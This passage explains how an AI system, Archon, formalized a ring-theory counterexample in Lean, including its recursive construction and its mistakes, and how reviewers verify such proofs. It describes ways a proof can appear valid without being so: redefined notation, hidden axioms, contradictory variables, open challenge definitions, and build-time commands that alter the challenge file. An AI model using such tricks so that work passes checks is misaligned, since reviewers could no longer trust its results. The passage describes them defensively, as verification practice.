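Mathlib still lacked Krull domains. In the Lean community's discussion *Dedekind ring* (Yang, 2024), Jz Pan asked in May 2025 whether Mathlib had them, and a quick search by Edward van de Meent found nothing. Pan had just written a definition for a separate project on Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory. Xavier Généreux asked for an update in January 2026, and nobody had replied by the end of February. In the May revision of their paper, Ju and colleagues also write that Mathlib has no definition of Krull domains.

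Archon's detour avoided the theory of Krull domains, so Mathlib still lacks it. The detour took less work for a single theorem, but the next project that needs Krull domains will have to build the theory or find its own way around it. If Archon had followed Heitmann, its code might have been a starting point for adding the theory to Mathlib, although someone would first have had to rewrite it to the library's standards.

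### Replacing the residue theorem

Archon found a similar workaround in its work on Problem 4 of FirstProof. The informal proof applied the residue theorem from complex analysis to a quotient $g/f$ of two polynomials. The theorem relates an integral around a closed curve to the behaviour of the function at points inside the curve where it becomes infinite. Proving it in Lean would have required contour integrals and a formal definition of the inside of a closed curve, and Mathlib had neither. Archon instead used the Euler–Jacobi formula, which gives the required sum by algebra alone.

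In its simplest form, the formula concerns a polynomial $f$ of degree $n$ with distinct roots $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ and a polynomial $g$ of degree at most $n-2$. It states that

$$\frac{g(r_1)}{f'(r_1)} + \cdots + \frac{g(r_n)}{f'(r_n)} = 0,$$

where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. The terms are the residues of $g/f$. An analyst would integrate $g/f$ around a larger and larger circle and show that the integral tends to zero.

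The algebraic proof uses Lagrange interpolation, which reconstructs a polynomial of degree less than $n$ from its values at $n$ points. If the leading coefficient of $f$ is 1, then $f'(r_i)$ is the product of the differences $r_i - r_j$ for $j \neq i$, and interpolation gives

$$g(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{g(r_i)}{f'(r_i)} \prod_{j\neq i}(X-r_j).$$

Each product on the right has leading term $X^{n-1}$, so the sum of the residues is the coefficient of $X^{n-1}$ in $g$. That coefficient is zero when $g$ has degree at most $n-2$. For example, let $f = X(X-1)(X-2)$ and $g = X$. The values of $f'$ at the roots 0, 1 and 2 are 2, −1 and 2, so the residues sum to $0 - 1 + 1 = 0$.

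Ju and colleagues write that the numerator in Problem 4 had a higher degree than the denominator. This reverses the usual condition and may be a slip. If the statement is correct, one can divide $g$ by $f$ and keep the remainder, which has the same values as $g$ at the roots of $f$. The sum of the residues is then the coefficient of $X^{n-1}$ in the remainder, and it need not be zero.

Archon found this replacement without human help, but it did not always look for an algebraic route when Mathlib lacked the analysis it needed. At another step of Problem 4, it spent a long time trying to count the roots of a polynomial with complex analysis, until a person suggested using the polynomial's coefficients.

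## Building the ring by transfinite recursion

Most of Archon's code proves that a certain ring $A$ exists. The ring must be a local UFD inside $T = \mathbb{C}[\![x,y,z]\!]/(x^2-yz)$ with completion $T$, and every nonzero prime ideal of $T$ must contain a nonzero element of $A$. Jensen's corollary guarantees such a ring, but its proof gives no formula for $A$. The construction starts with the rational numbers and adds elements of $T$. It takes $\mathfrak{c}$ steps, one for each complex number, which is too many to index by the natural numbers.

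### Recursion over ordinals

*Ordinals* continue the natural numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2, … is $\omega$, followed by $\omega+1$, $\omega+2$ and so on. Every non-empty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, so every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. A successor ordinal, such as 5 or $\omega+1$, comes immediately after another ordinal. A limit ordinal, such as $\omega$, has infinitely many ordinals before it, with no last one among them.

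The axiom of choice lets us list the members of any infinite set, indexed by ordinals, so that each member has fewer predecessors than the set has members. For example, each natural number has only finitely many predecessors in the usual order. In such a list of the complex numbers, each number has fewer than $\mathfrak{c}$ predecessors.

*Transfinite recursion* constructs an object for each ordinal from the objects for smaller ordinals. Lean supports this through *well-founded recursion*, which works for any order without infinite decreasing sequences. In such an order, every chain of dependencies between objects must end.

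For example, transfinite recursion can produce a set of points in the plane that contains exactly two points of every line. The plane has $\mathfrak{c}$ lines. The construction lists them as above, starts with the empty set and handles one line $L$ at each stage. If the set already contains two points of $L$, nothing is added. Otherwise, the construction adds the missing one or two, avoiding every line through two points already in the set. This is possible because there are fewer than $\mathfrak{c}$ such lines, each crosses $L$ at most once, and $L$ has $\mathfrak{c}$ points. At a limit stage, the construction takes the union of all earlier sets. No line contains three points of this union, because any three points of it already belong to some earlier set.

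The construction of $A$ is similar. Each stage handles one requirement and keeps the ring small enough for the next step. At a limit stage, the ring is the union of the earlier rings.

### N-subrings

Heitmann called the rings at the intermediate stages *N-subrings*. For Rethlas's ring $T$ with maximal ideal $M$, a subring $R$ is an N-subring if

1. $R$ is a UFD whose only maximal ideal is $M \cap R$,
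2. $R$ has fewer than $\mathfrak{c}$ elements, and
3. $P \cap R$ has height at most one for every height-one prime ideal $P$ of $T$.

Dugan and Loepp (2025), in *Completions of Extremely Noncatenary Noetherian UFDs*, define N-subrings for any complete local ring. In their version, the number of elements of $T/M$ replaces $\mathfrak{c}$, countable rings are allowed if $T/M$ is countable, and the associated primes of $T$ must meet $R$ only in zero, which is automatic when $T$ is a domain. An N-subring need not be Noetherian.

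The third condition means that two elements of $R$ without a common prime factor never lie in the same height-one prime of $T$. One countable UFD inside $T$ consists of the fractions $f/g$ of polynomials in $x$ and $y$ with rational coefficients, where $g$ has a nonzero constant term. In this ring $x$ and $y$ have no common prime factor, but both lie in the height-one prime $Q = (x,y)T$, so the ring is not an N-subring.

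Each new ring $S$ must also be an *A-extension* of the previous ring $R$. This means that $S$ is an N-subring containing $R$, that the prime elements of $R$ remain prime in $S$, and that $S$ has at most $\max(\aleph_0, |R|)$ elements.

Heitmann's construction does not control the generic formal fiber. In her 1997 paper, Loepp showed how to make the UFD $A$ contain nonzero elements of some primes of $T$ but not of others, assuming that $T$ is a domain and satisfies a condition due to Serre. Jensen replaced one of her lemmas with a version that needs neither assumption, although Rethlas's ring satisfies both. The fiber that Rethlas's argument requires is the easiest to arrange because it contains only the zero ideal, which has no nonzero elements for $A$ to avoid.

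### One successor stage

The first N-subring is the field of rational numbers. Each successor stage then handles one task, which is either a coset $u + M^2$ or a nonzero prime ideal $J$ of $T$. The coset is the set of all elements of $T$ that differ from $u$ by an element of $M^2$. The new ring must contain an element of the coset or, if the task is a prime ideal, a nonzero element of $J$. There are $\mathfrak{c}$ cosets and at most $\mathfrak{c}$ prime ideals, because each ideal has a finite generating set.

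Jensen assumes that $T$ has as many elements as $T/M$ because the construction may have as many tasks as $T$ has elements, but every stage must have fewer elements than $T/M$. Heitmann's theorem needs only the cosets of $M^2$, so it does not require this assumption.

**Adjoining an element.** Suppose the current ring is $R$ and the task is the coset $u + M^2$. The aim is to find an element $t$ of this coset that is *transcendental* over $R$ modulo each prime $P$ that is either the zero ideal or a height-one prime of $T$ containing a nonzero element of $R$. This means that a polynomial in $t$ with coefficients in $R$ lies in $P$ only if all its coefficients do.

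The new ring $S$ is $R[t]$ with inverses added for the polynomials outside $M$. It is a UFD because $R[t]$ is a polynomial ring over a UFD, and prime elements of $R$ remain prime in $S$. For the third condition, let $P$ be a height-one prime of $T$. If $P \cap R = pR$ for a prime element $p$, then the polynomials in $P$ are exactly the multiples of $p$. If $P \cap R = 0$, then inverting the nonzero elements of $R$ turns $R[t]$ into a polynomial ring in one variable over a field, where every nonzero prime has height one.

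It remains to find $t$. Each nonzero element of $R$ lies in finitely many height-one primes of $T$, so there are at most $\max(\aleph_0, |R|)$ relevant primes. Modulo each such prime $P$, at most $\max(\aleph_0, |R|)$ elements are not transcendental. So $t$ has to avoid fewer than $\mathfrak{c}$ cosets $r + P$.

Five elements $g_1, \ldots, g_5$ generate $M^2$. For each complex number $\lambda$, the coset contains

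$$t_\lambda = u + \lambda g_1 + \lambda^2 g_2 + \lambda^3 g_3 + \lambda^4 g_4 + \lambda^5 g_5 .$$

Suppose $r + P$ contains $t_\lambda$ for six values of $\lambda$. Then a polynomial in $\lambda$ of degree at most five, with coefficients $u-r, g_1, \ldots, g_5$, has six roots in the domain $T/P$. So all its coefficients are zero in $T/P$, and $P$ contains $M^2$. But the only prime ideal containing $M^2$ is $M$, which has height two. Each forbidden set therefore contains at most five of the elements $t_\lambda$, just as each forbidden line in the plane contains at most one point of $L$. There are $\mathfrak{c}$ elements $t_\lambda$ and fewer than $\mathfrak{c}$ forbidden sets, so some $t_\lambda$ lies in none of them.

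The same argument works for a prime ideal $J$, with $u = 0$ and generators of $J$ in place of the $g_i$. It fails only if $J$ lies inside one of the relevant height-one primes, in which case $J$ equals that prime and $R$ already meets $J$.

**Closing up.** Every finitely generated ideal $I$ of the final ring $A$ must satisfy $IT \cap A = I$. That is, if an element of $A$ is a combination of generators of $I$ with coefficients in $T$, then it is also a combination of them with coefficients in $A$.

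For an ideal with one generator, this follows from the third condition on N-subrings. Suppose $c = xy$, with $c$ and $y$ nonzero in $R$ and $x$ in $T$. We can cancel common prime factors, so assume $c$ and $y$ have none. If $y$ were not a unit, some height-one prime of $T$ would contain $y$ and therefore $c$. The third condition rules this out, so $y$ is a unit and divides $c$ in $R$.

Two generators require new elements. Suppose $c = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2$ with $c$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ in $R$ and $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $T$. After cancelling common factors, one can assume that $y_1$ and $y_2$ have no common prime factor. For any complex number $\lambda$,

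$$c = (x_1 + \lambda y_2)\,y_1 + (x_2 - \lambda y_1)\,y_2 .$$

The first new coefficient must be transcendental modulo the relevant primes that do not contain $y_2$, and the second modulo those that do not contain $y_1$. Each forbidden value of a coefficient rules out at most one $\lambda$, so fewer than $\mathfrak{c}$ values of $\lambda$ fail. By the third condition, no height-one prime contains both $y_1$ and $y_2$, so at least one of the two requirements applies to each relevant prime. Heitmann's intersection of two rings gives an A-extension that contains both coefficients, and Archon used Kaplansky's criterion to prove that this intersection is a UFD. An ideal with more generators reduces to this case, because adjoining a suitable coefficient for the last generator and subtracting that term from $c$ leaves an ideal with one fewer generator.

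This procedure repairs a single pair $(I, c)$, but $R$ has infinitely many pairs. Loepp and Simpson (2024), in *Noncatenary splinters in prime characteristic*, describe how to repair them all within a single successor stage of the main recursion. A shorter transfinite recursion runs through every pair in $R$ and produces a larger ring $R_1$. Since $R_1$ contains new elements and new ideals, the shorter recursion is repeated for $R_1$ to produce $R_2$, then $R_3$ and so on. Every pair in the union of these rings involves only finitely many elements, so it already appears in some $R_n$ and is repaired in $R_{n+1}$.

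Such a recursion also requires careful numbering. Loepp and Simpson let stage $\alpha$ handle the pair labelled by its immediate predecessor. If the list of pairs had a last member, no stage would handle it, so they choose an order with no last member. Their proof states this condition in half a sentence, but a formal proof that omitted it would fail at the last pair.

### Limit stages

At a limit ordinal, the new ring is the union of all earlier ones. A union of UFDs need not be a UFD. For example, the polynomials in $s$, in $\sqrt{s}$, in $\sqrt[4]{s}$ and so on form an increasing chain of UFDs, but in their union $s$ has no factorization into primes, because one can keep taking square roots.

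A-extensions prevent this. Every nonzero nonunit in the union belongs to some stage and has a prime factorization there. Its prime factors remain prime at all later stages, and therefore in the union. The third condition also holds in the union. If two elements of the union lie in the same height-one prime of $T$, they both belong to some earlier stage, where they have a common prime factor. That factor is still prime in the union.

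The size condition needs more care. The natural choice is to require that every stage have fewer than $\mathfrak{c}$ elements, but this may not survive a limit. The usual axioms of set theory allow $\mathfrak{c}$ to equal $\aleph_{\omega_1}$, where $\omega_1$ is the first ordinal with uncountably many predecessors. In that case, a union of $\aleph_1$ sets can have $\mathfrak{c}$ elements even if each set has fewer. The recursion therefore has to carry the sharper bound

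$$|R_\alpha| \leq \max(\aleph_0,\ |\{\gamma : \gamma \leq \alpha\}|).$$

A union of $|\alpha|$ rings, each with at most $\max(\aleph_0, |\alpha|)$ elements, also has at most $\max(\aleph_0, |\alpha|)$ elements. Every stage of the main recursion has fewer than $\mathfrak{c}$ predecessors, so its ring has fewer than $\mathfrak{c}$ elements.

### Why the completion is T

The union of all the stages is $A$. It is a UFD by the same argument as at a limit stage, and it meets every nonzero prime of $T$ because each one was a task. Unlike the stages, $A$ is not an N-subring, since it has $\mathfrak{c}$ elements. It must have that many because its quotient by its maximal ideal is $\mathbb{C}$.

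The completion of $A$ is $T$ by a criterion of Heitmann, which applies to a subring $R$ of $T$ with a single maximal ideal $\mathfrak{m} = M \cap R$. If $R$ meets every coset of $M^2$ and every finitely generated ideal $I$ of $R$ satisfies $IT \cap R = I$, then $R$ is Noetherian and its completion is $T$.

Since $R$ meets every coset of $M^2$, each element of $M$ is the sum of an element of $\mathfrak{m}$ and an element of $M^2$, so $\mathfrak{m}$ generates $M$ by Nakayama's lemma. Finitely many elements of $\mathfrak{m}$ then generate $M$, and by the condition on ideals they also generate $\mathfrak{m}$. Hence $R$ meets every coset of $M^k$ and $M^k \cap R = \mathfrak{m}^k$ for every $k$. So $R/\mathfrak{m}^k$ and $T/M^k$ are the same ring for every $k$, and these quotients determine the completion. $R$ is also Noetherian. For any ideal $I$ of $R$, finitely many elements of $I$ generate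 $IT$ because $T$ is Noetherian, and by the condition on ideals they also generate $I$.

Jensen cites Heitmann's 1993 paper for the criterion, but Loepp and Simpson cite one from 1994, which was not among the six papers in Archon's reference folder. If the 1994 citation is right, Archon may have had to come up with its own proof.

### Archon's first attempt

According to Ju and colleagues, Archon tried to obtain the ring from Zorn's lemma before it used this recursion. A *chain* in an ordered collection is a subset in which any two members are comparable. By Zorn's lemma, if every chain has an upper bound in the collection, the collection has a maximal member, one with nothing above it. Algebraists often use the lemma instead of transfinite recursion because it avoids ordinals.

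Ju and colleagues do not say which collection Archon applied the lemma to, but the obvious choices fail. There is no maximal N-subring, because adjoining a transcendental element always gives a larger one. Without the size condition, maximal rings exist but can be the wrong ones.

One of these is the ring $R = \mathbb{C}[\![y,z]\!]$ of power series in $y$ and $z$. It is a UFD and satisfies the third condition. Every element of $T$ has the form $g + xh$ with $g$ and $h$ in $R$, so any larger UFD $S$ inside $T$ contains such an element with $h \neq 0$. Then $x$ is a fraction of two elements of $S$, and its square $yz$ lies in $S$. If the square of such a fraction lies in a UFD, the fraction does too, so $x$ lies in $S$ and $S = T$. This is impossible because $T$ is not a UFD. So $R$ is maximal, although it contains no element of the coset $x + M^2$ and is its own completion.

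The recursion avoids such dead ends by keeping every stage so small that $T$ still contains suitable transcendental elements. Zorn's lemma gives no control over how the maximal ring is built. Archon could have applied it instead to partial histories of the recursion, ordered by continuation, since a maximal history has completed every task, but it would still have had to define the stages and prove all the required properties.

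Archon's other mistake was to treat "fewer than $\mathfrak{c}$ elements" as "countable". The two are equivalent only under the *Continuum Hypothesis*, the statement that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of complex numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory neither refute nor prove it, and Lean's standard axioms do not settle it either.

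The rings at all stages before $\omega_1$ are countable. If the Continuum Hypothesis holds, there are no further stages and the assumption is harmless. If it fails, most of the tasks remain at stage $\omega_1$, where the ring can already be uncountable. A smaller field of coefficients would not have helped, because a power series ring over any field has at least $\mathfrak{c}$ elements, and Jensen's corollary requires the field to have as many elements as $T$.

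Ju and colleagues note that the source papers do not explicitly warn against these mistakes. Jensen does give a hint, using one lemma to find the element to adjoin if $R$ is countable and another if it is not. The second lemma would be unnecessary if every stage over $\mathbb{C}$ were countable.

The mistakes showed up later in the proof, when Archon could not establish the size bounds that the algebraic steps needed and the closure conditions failed at limit stages. Ju and colleagues report that Archon, without human guidance, traced these failures back to Zorn's lemma and the countability assumption.

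The second mistake is particularly hard for a machine to detect. Even a system like Goedel-Architect, which looks for proofs that a lemma is false, could not find it, because the claim that all sets smaller than $\mathfrak{c}$ are countable can be neither proved nor disproved. An agent has to recognize the claim as the Continuum Hypothesis or find a proof that does not need it.

### The repair

Archon replaced Zorn's lemma with explicit well-founded recursion on ordinals and reworked every size argument to use general cardinal arithmetic. The change affected interdependent files throughout the `Jensen` directory and took several sessions, so Archon had to keep the new plan consistent across them. Ju and colleagues do not say how many sessions there were or how many of the 80 hours went into the first attempt.

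At the centre of the new version is a record type that bundles each stage with its predecessor and with proofs of the properties that later stages need. Ju and colleagues do not print the code, but a simplified version might look like this:

```lean
structure Stage (α : Ordinal) where
  prev : Subring T
  ring : Subring T
  nSubring  : IsNSubring ring
  extension : IsAExtension prev ring
  closed    : IsClosedUp ring
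  card_le   : Cardinal.mk ring ≤
    max Cardinal.aleph0 (α + 1).card
```

The first two fields are rings and the other four are proofs. The last proof is of the size bound, since the predecessors of $\alpha + 1$ are exactly the ordinals $\gamma \leq \alpha$.

The proofs belong in the record because each step depends on them. For example, a transcendental element is guaranteed to exist only if the current ring is small, so Lean cannot construct the next ring without a proof that it is small. On paper, an author can define all the rings first and verify their properties afterwards, or do both at once without saying so.

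Limit stages add a difficulty that the papers do not mention. When Lean constructs stage $\omega$, the recursion supplies a record for every natural number, but neither the recursion nor the records' types guarantee that, for example, the ring at stage 3 lies inside the ring at stage 5. Without such inclusions, the union might not be a ring. One common remedy is to define the limit as the union if the earlier rings form a chain and as a default ring otherwise, then prove by induction that the default never occurs. Storing each stage's predecessor and the extension relation provides the facts needed for such an induction.

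The directory separates the algebra from the recursion. The table matches its modules to the published results behind them:

| Part of the construction | Published source | Module in `Jensen/` |
|---|---|---|
| N-subrings and A-extensions | Heitmann | `NSubring.lean` |
| Adjoining a transcendental element | Loepp's Lemma 11, Jensen's Lemma 2.1 | `Adjoin/` |
| Closing up finitely generated ideals | Loepp's Theorem 6 | `CloseUp/` |
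| Unique factorization in the intersection ring | Heitmann's Lemma 4, with a different proof | `KrullDomain/` |
| Unions at limit stages | Heitmann's Lemma 6 | `TransfiniteUnion.lean` |
| The main recursion | Loepp's Lemmas 13–16 | `Construction/` |

With this repair, Archon returned to the published method, which builds a recursive sequence of rings and takes unions at limit ordinals. Archon didn't need a new strategy, but it had to recognize that its shortcut could not work and then supply the details that Jensen had called unnecessary to repeat. Following the papers from the start would probably have saved time.

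## Checking that the code proves the right theorem

A reviewer who wants to rely on Archon's theorem has to confirm that the proof is complete and that the theorem answers Anderson's question. The second check requires reading only about 30 lines.

### Building the project

The reviewer first runs `lake build`, which compiles the project and sends each proof to the kernel. Ju and colleagues report that the whole project builds without errors. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who claim a verified proof, requires the code to come as a complete repository. A repository fixes the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, which change so often that a standalone file may compile on one computer and fail on another.

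`lake build` normally compiles only the files that the project's root file imports, directly or through other files. If nothing imported `Anderson/Main.lean`, the build would succeed without checking the main theorem.

The reviewer then searches the source for ways around a proof:

```text
grep -rnE "sorry|axiom|native_decide|skipKernelTC" --include="*.lean" .
```

The command finds `sorry` and `axiom`. It also finds `native_decide`, which makes a proof rely on the output of compiled code, and `debug.skipKernelTC`, which turns off the kernel's check. Some matches are harmless, such as a comment that mentions axioms. Archon's final phase includes a similar search.

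A text search can miss an escape that sits in an imported library or that a macro generates. It is safer to ask Lean:

```lean
import Anderson.Main
#print axioms main_theorem
```

Lean follows the proof through every lemma it uses and lists all the axioms it finds. A `sorry` in the proof or any of those lemmas appears in the list as the axiom `sorryAx`. For a finished proof, the list contains at most `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`.

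### The three standard axioms

Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Axioms and Computation* explains what each axiom adds to Lean's logic.

- **`propext`** makes two statements equal if each implies the other. A proof can then replace one with the other inside any larger statement. For example, it can exchange "every ideal has a finite set of generators" for "no chain of ideals grows forever".
- **`Quot.sound`** makes related elements equal in a quotient. Without it, Lean can form the quotient of the natural numbers by the relation "same remainder modulo 7", but cannot prove that 3 and 10 become the same element. In Archon's project, the axiom makes $x^2$ and $yz$ equal in $T$. It also implies that two functions are equal if they agree on every input, so two power series with the same coefficients are equal.
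- **`Classical.choice`** picks an element of any non-empty type without a rule for finding it. The transfinite construction needs this whenever many transcendental elements would do and none stands out. Together with the other two axioms, it implies that every statement is either true or false.

Any other axiom needs its own justification. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* shows how a single false axiom yields a proof that 2 = 5. Even a true axiom has a drawback. In a December 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute wrote that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust", although he did not rule out axioms for important earlier results that are too hard to formalize.

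### Comparing the theorem with a specification

The list of axioms gives no information about what the theorem means. Lean lets authors redefine its notation, so a statement can differ from what it appears to be:

```lean
local infixl:65 (priority := high) " + " => Nat.mul

theorem strange : 1 + 0 = 0 := rfl
```

The first line turns `+` into multiplication. The theorem is therefore the true statement that 1 times 0 is 0, and it compiles without any axioms. A reviewer could easily overlook such a line in a project of 19,448 lines.

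Code can fail to match a paper's claim without any trick. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, the code for about 38 papers does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the full conjecture.

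Comparator, the tool that Ju and colleagues used, looks for such mismatches. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends it for any proof that might be malicious, a category in which the manual includes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. The tool takes a *challenge* file, which states the theorem with a `sorry` in place of the proof, and a *solution* file, which contains the proof. For Archon's project, the settings could look like this:

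```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Anderson.Main",
  "theorem_names": ["main_theorem"],
  "permitted_axioms":
    ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": false
}
```

According to the documentation of Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then works as follows:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what they can change on the computer.
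2. It exports the compiled results as plain data, so that no code from the project can interfere with the later steps.
3. It compares the two versions of the theorem's statement, including every definition that the statement depends on.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It runs the exported proof through the kernel again.

The third step would expose the false addition above, because `+` means ordinary addition in the challenge file. This step would also fail if `IsQuasiComplete` had one definition in Archon's `Basic.lean` and another in the challenge file. Archon's project passed all the checks, so it proves the theorem exactly as the challenge file states it, from the three standard axioms.

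Lean files can run arbitrary commands while they compile, so building an untrusted project could alter the challenge file before Comparator reads it. Comparator's guarantee therefore applies only if nobody has already compiled the solution on the same system. A cautious reviewer runs Comparator on a clean machine and uses a separate copy for `lake build`.

Comparator also needs a challenge that settles the answer in advance. Its documentation warns about challenges that leave a definition open, as this one would:

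```lean
def answer : Prop := sorry
theorem anderson : AndersonQuestion ↔ answer := sorry
```

A solution could define `answer` as `AndersonQuestion` and prove that the question is equivalent to itself. Archon's challenge file avoids this by stating the negative answer outright.

### Reading the specification

The challenge file, `Challenge.lean`, imports three files from Mathlib, defines the two properties and states the main theorem. A reviewer can compare it with Anderson's definitions clause by clause:

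| In `Challenge.lean` | What it means | In Anderson's definition |
|---|---|---|
| `A : ℕ → Ideal R` | A sequence of ideals, starting at index 0 | A sequence $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ |
| `Antitone A` | Later ideals lie inside earlier ones | $A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \cdots$ |
| `∀ (k : ℕ), ∃ s` | For every $k$ there is an index $s$ | For every $k \geq 1$ there is an $s_k$ |
| `⨅ n, A n` | The intersection of all the ideals | $\bigcap_n A_n$ |
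| `(IsLocalRing.maximalIdeal R) ^ k` | The $k$-th power of the maximal ideal | $M^k$ |
| `⊔` | The sum of two ideals | $+$ |
| `≤` | Is contained in | $\subseteq$ |
| `(⨅ n, A n) = ⊥` | The intersection is zero (weak version only) | $\bigcap_n A_n = 0$ |

The symbol `⊔`, which resembles the union sign, stands for the smallest ideal containing both ideals. This is their sum, so the clause matches.

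The other visible difference is that Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which can make a true statement false. Xena's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n \geq 3$. This is false in Lean because $a$, $b$ and $c$ can all be 0. In `Challenge.lean` it makes no difference. Starting a sequence at $A_0$ only renumbers it, and the extra case $k = 0$ always holds because $M^0$ is the whole ring.

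In the main theorem, `R : Type` is a collection of objects, `CommRing R` gives it commutative addition and multiplication, and `IsLocalRing R` and `IsNoetherianRing R` require the ring to be local and Noetherian, as in Anderson's question. The rest of the statement is `IsWeaklyQuasiComplete R ∧ ¬ IsQuasiComplete R`, which means that $R$ is weakly quasi-complete but not quasi-complete.

A reviewer should also read the code above the theorem. Rute warns that an author can make a proof look convincing by declaring contradictory variables there, since anything follows from a contradiction. `Challenge.lean` has a `variable` line that declares a local ring for the two definitions. The theorem introduces its own `R` after `∃`, so that line adds no hidden assumption.

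### If the Noetherian condition were missing

The two definitions apply to any local ring, so only the clause `IsNoetherianRing R` in the main theorem requires the counterexample to be Noetherian. Without that clause, the theorem would be much easier to prove and would not answer Anderson's question.

To see this, take a field $F$ and symbols $s, v_1, v_2, v_3, \ldots$, and let $R$ consist of all finite sums

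$$c + c_1v_1 + \cdots + c_nv_n + ds$$

with coefficients in $F$. Multiplication follows the rules $v_i^2 = s$ for every $i$, $v_iv_j = 0$ for $i \neq j$, and $v_is = s^2 = 0$. This is a local ring whose maximal ideal $M$ consists of the elements with $c = 0$, and $M^2$ consists of the multiples $ds$.

Every nonzero ideal of $R$ contains $s$. If an element of $M$ has a nonzero coefficient $c_i$, multiplying it by $v_i$ gives $c_is$, and otherwise the element is a multiple of $s$. So if a decreasing chain of ideals has intersection zero, one of the ideals is zero. That ideal lies inside every $M^k$, so $R$ is weakly quasi-complete.

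Let $A_n$ be the ideal generated by $v_n, v_{n+1}, v_{n+2}, \ldots$. The intersection of these ideals is $M^2$, so quasi-completeness would require some $A_n$ to lie inside $M^2$. But each $A_n$ contains $v_n$, which is not in $M^2$, so $R$ is not quasi-complete.

This argument takes a few lines, while Archon's construction of a Noetherian example takes about 15,000. If the Noetherian clause were missing from both `Challenge.lean` and the project, Comparator would approve the easy proof. Only someone who knew that Anderson's question concerns Noetherian rings would notice the omission.

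### If a definition were slightly wrong

A small change to a definition can also make the theorem false. Suppose the file had chosen the index before the power:

```lean
def SwappedQuasiComplete : Prop :=
  ∀ A : ℕ → Ideal R, Antitone A → ∃ s, ∀ k,
    A s ≤ (⨅ n, A n) ⊔ IsLocalRing.maximalIdeal R ^ k
```

If a definition mistakenly required a single index $s$ to work for every $k$, the chain would have to stop shrinking at $A_s$, because in a Noetherian local ring only elements of $\bigcap_n A_n$ lie in $\bigcap_n A_n + M^k$ for every $k$. If both definitions had this mistake, the weak property applied to the chain $M, M^2, M^3, \ldots$ would make some power of $M$ zero. Every decreasing chain of ideals in such a Noetherian ring stops, so the weak property would imply the full one. The main theorem would then be false, and Archon could not have proved it.

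If the mistake were only in the full definition, the theorem would be trivial, because the ring of fractions with odd denominators is weakly quasi-complete but its chain $M, M^2, M^3, \ldots$ never stops shrinking. Omitting `Antitone A` from the full definition would cause a similar problem, because the complete ring $\mathbb{C}[\![X,Y]\!]$ of power series would not count as quasi-complete. The alternating sequence $(X), (Y), (X), (Y), \ldots$ has intersection $(XY)$, and neither $(X)$ nor $(Y)$ lies inside $(XY) + M^2$.

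The main theorem claims that a ring has the weak property but lacks the full one, so a reviewer should check that the code's definition of the weak property is not too easy to satisfy and that its definition of the full property is not too hard to satisfy.

Archon's proof of Chevalley's theorem, that complete rings are quasi-complete, also tests the full definition. If that definition contained either of the mistakes, or left out the intersection (the mistake discussed earlier), a complete ring such as $\mathbb{C}[\![X,Y]\!]$ would fail to be quasi-complete, so the proof could not have compiled. However, the proof would not expose a missing Noetherian condition in the main theorem.

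Where Mathlib lacks the needed definitions, a specification can be far longer. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports having met no one yet who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

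### What each check can miss

The table shows where a reviewer would find different kinds of error:

| Error | How a reviewer finds it |
|---|---|
| A lemma still contains `sorry` | Listing the axioms |
| The project assumes a cited theorem as an axiom | Listing the axioms |
| The build skips the main file | Checking the imports, or Comparator |
| The code redefines notation or proves a weaker theorem | Comparator |
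| A program adds a theorem without sending it to the kernel | Comparator |
| The kernel accepts an invalid proof because of a bug | Other proof checkers |
| The specification omits the Noetherian condition | Reading it |
| Someone had already answered the question | Searching the literature |

None of these checks can detect the last error. If Archon had formalized Problem 8b, on rings of polynomial quotients, instead of 8a, the code could have passed every check even though Farley had published the answer in 2016. Priority can also be hard to settle when nobody has published yet. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge released his proof. Mathematicians were still working through Masullo's draft in late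 November, and they could not determine whether his argument was also correct by checking Alpöge's code.

### The human check of Rethlas's proof

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their May 2026 paper that Shiji Lyu checked the informal proof. That check did not depend on Lean or on Archon's translation. A specialist can also judge things that no proof checker tests, such as whether the solver has interpreted the problem correctly.

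Reading is less reliable for small details. In the version that Jiang and colleagues print, one sentence states that $A/aA$ is not a domain, and the next describes it as a one-dimensional domain. The first sentence should refer to the completion of $A/aA$. A mathematician will easily correct this, but Lean would not accept a proof that confused the two rings. Archon's `quotient_not_analytically_irreducible` correctly states that the completion is not a domain.

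Lyu's reading supports the mathematical argument and its relevance to Anderson's question, while the Lean proof rules out mistakes in individual steps.

### How the Lean community checked the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how the same procedure works on a project almost 900 times as long as Archon's. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on November 21, one day after its release.

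The specification was easier to read than the one for Anderson's question because Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The communities wrote a file that isolates this statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people also compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof.

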